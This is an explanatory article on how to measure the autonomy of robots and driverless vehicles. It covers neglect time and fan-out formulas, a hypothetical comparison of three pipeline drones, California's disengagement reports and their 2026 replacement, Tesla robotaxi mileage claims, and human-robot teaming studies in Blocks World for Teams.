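| 3 | 6 | 60 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 80 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 100 |

A Level 4 car has four-fifths of the autonomy of a Level 5 car by one calculation and one-twentieth by the other. Antsaklis points out that the two scales no longer multiply to a constant. Nothing about the cars makes either scale more correct, so the formula is mostly a way to organize an evaluator's judgments. It is still a useful reminder that a low intervention count is weak evidence of autonomy unless the vehicle achieved something under difficult conditions.

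### Neglect time and fan-out

Researchers who study how people work with robots took a more practical approach and timed the people. One way to characterize a mobile robot's autonomy, according to Goodrich and Schultz (2007), in *Human-Robot Interaction*, is how long its operator can neglect it. Neglect time, NT, is the time before an unattended vehicle's performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time, IT, is how long the operator then needs to bring the vehicle back to full performance. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich used the two to estimate fan-out, the number of similar vehicles that one operator can handle:

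FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

If a drone can work for nine minutes after each minute of attention, its operator can look after nine others before returning to it, so the fan-out is 10. NASA's scale for high-altitude aircraft used the same arithmetic when it assigned one pilot five aircraft that each needed 20% of the pilot's attention.

To measure neglect time, testers give the vehicle a task, leave it alone and record its performance until that performance drops below the threshold. They repeat this in harder surroundings, where neglect time is usually shorter. The result depends heavily on the threshold. If acceptable performance means staying airborne and undamaged, the operator can neglect drone A for a whole flight, but if it means making progress along the pipeline, A's neglect time ends when the drone meets smoke.

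Fan-out also depends on the operator's equipment. A better screen that cuts the interaction time from 60 seconds to 30 raises the fan-out in the example from 10 to 19 without any change to the drones.

The formula assumes that vehicles take turns asking for attention. In practice two may need help together, and the operator may not notice that one of them is waiting. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time, WT, to the interaction time:

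FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Adding two minutes of waiting lowers the fan-out in the example from 10 to 4. In simulations, including waiting time cut the predicted number of aircraft one operator could control by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation.

Waymo's driverless taxis show the same problem on a larger scale. About 70 remote agents are on duty for some 3,000 cars, so if every car were on the road, each could use an average of at most 84 seconds of an agent's time per hour. During the San Francisco power failure, however, many cars sent requests for help at once, and the average did not indicate how long each had to wait.

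Julie Adams and colleagues, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), studied a military exercise in which individual commanders each directed more than 100 air and ground vehicles. It was part of a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Software estimated the commanders' workload from sensors they wore. The estimate often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commanders completed their missions. They did this partly by ordering groups of vehicles to carry out prepared tactics, so one interaction could cover many vehicles. The result is evidence that one person can direct a swarm, but not that each vehicle could operate without help for a hundred times as long as it takes to give it an order.

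### The share of runs that succeed without help

None of these times shows whether the vehicle finishes the job. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, define a measure that does. A robot's behavior potential, BP, is the set of all the runs it could produce within a time limit, from every starting condition. Its success potential, SP, contains only the runs that reach a goal. They call the ratio fulfillment:

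Fulfillment = |SP| / |BP|

A fulfillment of 1 means the robot always succeeds without help. A thermostat connected to a powerful enough air conditioner has a fulfillment of 1 if its goal is to keep a room at or below a set temperature. Goodrich and colleagues observe that the thermostat needs no help but can't do much, so they treat the size of the behavior potential as a separate quantity.

They illustrate the idea with a simulated robot that has to cross a grid with narrow passages. The first robot moves in the direction it chose only 40% of the time, and the best strategy it can calculate is to stay near its starting corner to avoid hitting the walls. The second moves as intended 90% of the time, and its fulfillment is high. They also gave the second robot more time and made it value distant rewards more, so better steering was not the only cause of the difference. The example is still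 a useful warning that a robot can follow its best available strategy and need help anyway.

Fulfillment depends on which starting conditions the evaluator includes. A ground robot that starts its run by falling from an airplane will fail, however good its software is. Goodrich and colleagues therefore define a second version of success potential that covers only specified starting conditions. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) similarly judges autonomy by the diversity of situations in which a system performs well enough without help. A car that can complete a journey only on a clear highway is less autonomous than one that can also drive through dense city traffic.

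Meakin (2021), in *Quantifying Turing*, starts instead from changes in the surroundings. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, reproduces the ratio, which he says Meakin maps onto the human independence axis of ALFUS:

(environmental changes − supervisor interactions) / environmental changes

If a drone meets ten changes and its supervisor interacts with it twice, the ratio is (10 − 2)/10, or 0.8. The ratio favors vehicles that face many changes without contacting anyone, so a flight with few changes can't score high. But it doesn't measure whether the vehicle responded well, and it turns negative if the supervisor sends several messages about each change.

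Meakin also separates independence during a mission from independence during preparation. Drone A needs no human help in flight, but a person chose all its waypoints beforehand, so counting only what happens in flight would leave out that work.

Hrabia and colleagues (2015) instead combined scores for abilities such as planning, learning and perception into one number. Pittman proposes estimating the autonomy of an unfamiliar machine, without access to its design, by comparing its sequence of actions with a table of human ones and counting the edits needed to turn one into the other. He presents this as a theoretical framework and reports no tests. Pipeline drones A, B and C would be hard to tell apart with this method on a clear day, when they fly the same route in the same way.

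### A hundred flights for each drone

Suppose the company flies drones A, B and C 100 times each along the pipeline. Smoke blocks the route on 40 of each drone's flights, and every drone completes the other 60. A completes only those 60, with no interventions. B completes 95 in total with 40 approvals, because it asks permission for each detour and its operator accepts its first proposal every time. C completes 85 in total with no interventions.

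| Drone | Completed, of 60 clear flights | Completed, of 40 blocked flights | All completed flights | Interventions | Completed without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, follows a fixed plan | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| B, asks before each detour | 60 | 35 | 95 | 40 | 60 |
| C, takes its own detours | 60 | 25 | 85 | 0 | 85 |

B has the highest total success. A and C tie for the fewest interventions, although A gave up on every blocked flight. C has the most successes without intervention, and A and B tie at 60. Meakin's ratio, counting each blocked flight as one environmental change, is 1 for A and C and 0 for B. Goals per intervention can't rank the three, because it is undefined for A and C, which had no interventions.

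B has the better planner. It found a usable detour on 35 of 40 blocked flights, compared with 25 of 40 for C. The samples are small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 43 percentage points in B's favor. B is still the less autonomous vehicle, because none of those 35 flights would have finished without the operator's help. A company that wants the most pictures should buy B and pay someone to answer its requests, or buy C if nobody will be available.

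The operator never rejected a route, so B should complete about 95 flights unaided and overtake C if its approval setting is switched off. The company would have to fly B again to confirm this.

B needs little of its operator's time. If each approval takes two minutes and each flight lasts 100 minutes, B takes up 80 minutes of operator time in 10,000 minutes of flight, which gives a fan-out of 125 before counting any waiting. B looks very autonomous by this measure, but the measure would be a poor basis for sending B behind a hill that cuts off its radio, where it could not get an approval.

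Clearer weather would also change the results. If smoke blocked only ten flights in 100, A would complete 90 without help instead of 60, and would appear to have improved by half even though its software was the same. C would complete about 96, so the gap between them would shrink from 25 flights to six.

### What California counted

The best-known public count of interventions comes from California. From 2014 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing driverless cars to report each "disengagement", broadly an occasion when a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or some other concern. The last such reports, which cover December 2024 to November 2025, include more than 9 million test miles on public roads, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Consumer Watchdog's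 *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* gives the totals for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Taken at face value, the figures make Zoox's cars three times as autonomous as Waymo's and more than 90 times as autonomous as Nuro's. Chance doesn't explain the gaps, because even allowing for the small number of Zoox's disengagements, its true average was probably at least 39,000 miles per disengagement. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that opposes Uber's attempt to limit its liability for crashes, used the figures to argue that Uber's partner Nuro was not ready to carry passengers. But the DMV warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies, and there are several reasons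 to heed that warning.

Companies tested in different places and for different purposes. A company can improve its average by repeating an easy route or worsen it by moving to harder streets, just as clear weather improves drone A's record. Nuro's average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Its software may have got worse, but harder driving could also explain the drop.

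The reports also left out commercial service, because companies with a deployment permit didn't have to report disengagements on those trips. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), so its 3.3 million test miles in the last reporting year are a small and possibly unrepresentative part of its driving. Across all companies, nearly half of the test miles had no driver aboard. In those cars, a disengagement could only mean that somebody or something deactivated the system for safety, which is different from a nervous driver taking the wheel.

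Definitions of a disengagement also differed. The California Assembly paper describes the old rule as covering failures of the technology and occasions when safety required the driver to take over. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes it as covering any deactivation, even a precautionary or routine one. Only the DMV's reading would count a driver who took over simply to pull into a depot. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams reported different things. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the companies themselves questioned the data, although it was the only standardized public measure in the country.

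### Cautious drivers and simulated crashes

Even with one definition of an intervention and one route, the count partly depends on how cautious the safety driver is. A driver who takes over whenever a cyclist wobbles gives the car a worse record than one who waits to see what it does, though the car might have passed the cyclist safely in both cases. Publishing the figures makes this worse, because a company that wants a good average has a reason to discourage its drivers from taking over early, even though their job includes doing so.

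Engineers can estimate which takeovers prevented a collision by simulating what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Waymo did so in a 2020 report on 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix with safety drivers, plus a small number of miles without them. It listed 47 collisions and lesser contacts, 29 of which occurred only in simulation because a driver had taken over on the road. The result depends on how realistically the simulation represents other people on the road, who might have braked or swerved.

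California stopped using disengagements as a measure in April 2026. The DMV concluded that they offered no meaningful safety insights, and that a count should reflect actual performance rather than "operational decisions or conservative safety practices". Companies now report system failures that lead a test driver to take over, along with sudden braking during testing, crashes and total miles. They must also report "immobilizations", in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, either in person or remotely.

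The new figures should be better evidence of safety, but they are an incomplete measure of autonomy because they leave out some of the help that cars get from people. A car that stops, gets advice from a remote agent and then drives on by itself doesn't fit the definition of an immobilization, so most of the cars that waited for answers during the San Francisco power failure would probably not count. Remote advice is now one of the main ways people help driverless cars, and Senator Markey found that companies have been unwilling to disclose how often it happens.

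In July 2026, Tesla reported that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 "unsupervised" miles with "zero notable incidents", according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026). By September 3, the total had passed a million. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) specifies that these miles were driven without a safety monitor in the car. The cars may still have had help from remote staff, including remote driving, which Tesla allows as a last resort.

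*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a pseudonymous newsletter, used federal crash reports to count five interventions by remote operators. The newsletter is a weak source, and crash reports omit trips on which remote help prevented a crash, so the count can't be turned into a rate. A record of no "notable" incidents over 380,000 miles doesn't establish much either. Even if "notable" had a fixed meaning, zero incidents in that distance would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as one every 127,000 miles.

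Militaries usually publish even less about their trials. In 2023 DARPA and the US Air Force let AI software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a piloted F-16. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off, but DARPA announced in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights, which were part of a program of 21 test flights. Zero interventions means more in a dogfight than on a clear highway because the task is harder. But DARPA did not publish who won, and a vehicle can have zero interventions and still fail, as Drone A did on every difficult flight.

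### Blocks World for Teams

In all these counts, help from a person is a sign of weakness. Goodrich and Schultz instead consider autonomy useful only if it supports beneficial interaction between people and robots. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who base coactive design on how people and machines depend on each other, tested whether making a robot more autonomous improves its team.

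The study used a computer game called Blocks World for Teams, in which players carry colored blocks from a set of rooms to a drop zone in a fixed order of colors. Players can't see one another, and they can see blocks only in the room they are in. The game is easy for one player, but two have to coordinate, because both may go for the same red block while nobody looks for the blue one that comes next.

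In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), Johnson and colleagues paired a person with a software-controlled robot and varied the robot's autonomy, from doing only what the person initiated to choosing and fetching blocks by itself. More autonomy gave people less work but made the robot's behavior harder to follow, and beyond some point that difficulty could outweigh the work saved. They concluded that increasing autonomy without supporting the teammates' dependence on one another leads to worse results than the team could achieve.

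The game is far simpler than flying a drone, and its rules make coordination unusually important. A robot working alone in a mine or under sea ice has no partner who could be confused by its choices. The experiment also combined choosing blocks independently with not telling the partner, but a robot that chooses its own blocks could still tell its partner which one it had gone to get.

Maaike Harbers, with Bradshaw, Johnson and others, tested something close to that remedy in the same game. In *Explanation and Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (2011), the software players explained their behavior to their human teammates. The explanations improved people's experience but did not always improve the team's performance. Telling a partner more therefore helps only if the partner can use the information in time.

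Someone measuring autonomy has to decide whether such messages count as interventions. If drone C sent its smoke map to the operator, who used it to send another drone to an open section of the pipeline, the company would get more pictures in a day, and C would still choose its own detours. Counting every contact between C and its operator would lower C's score, while counting only the decisions the operator made for C would leave it unchanged.
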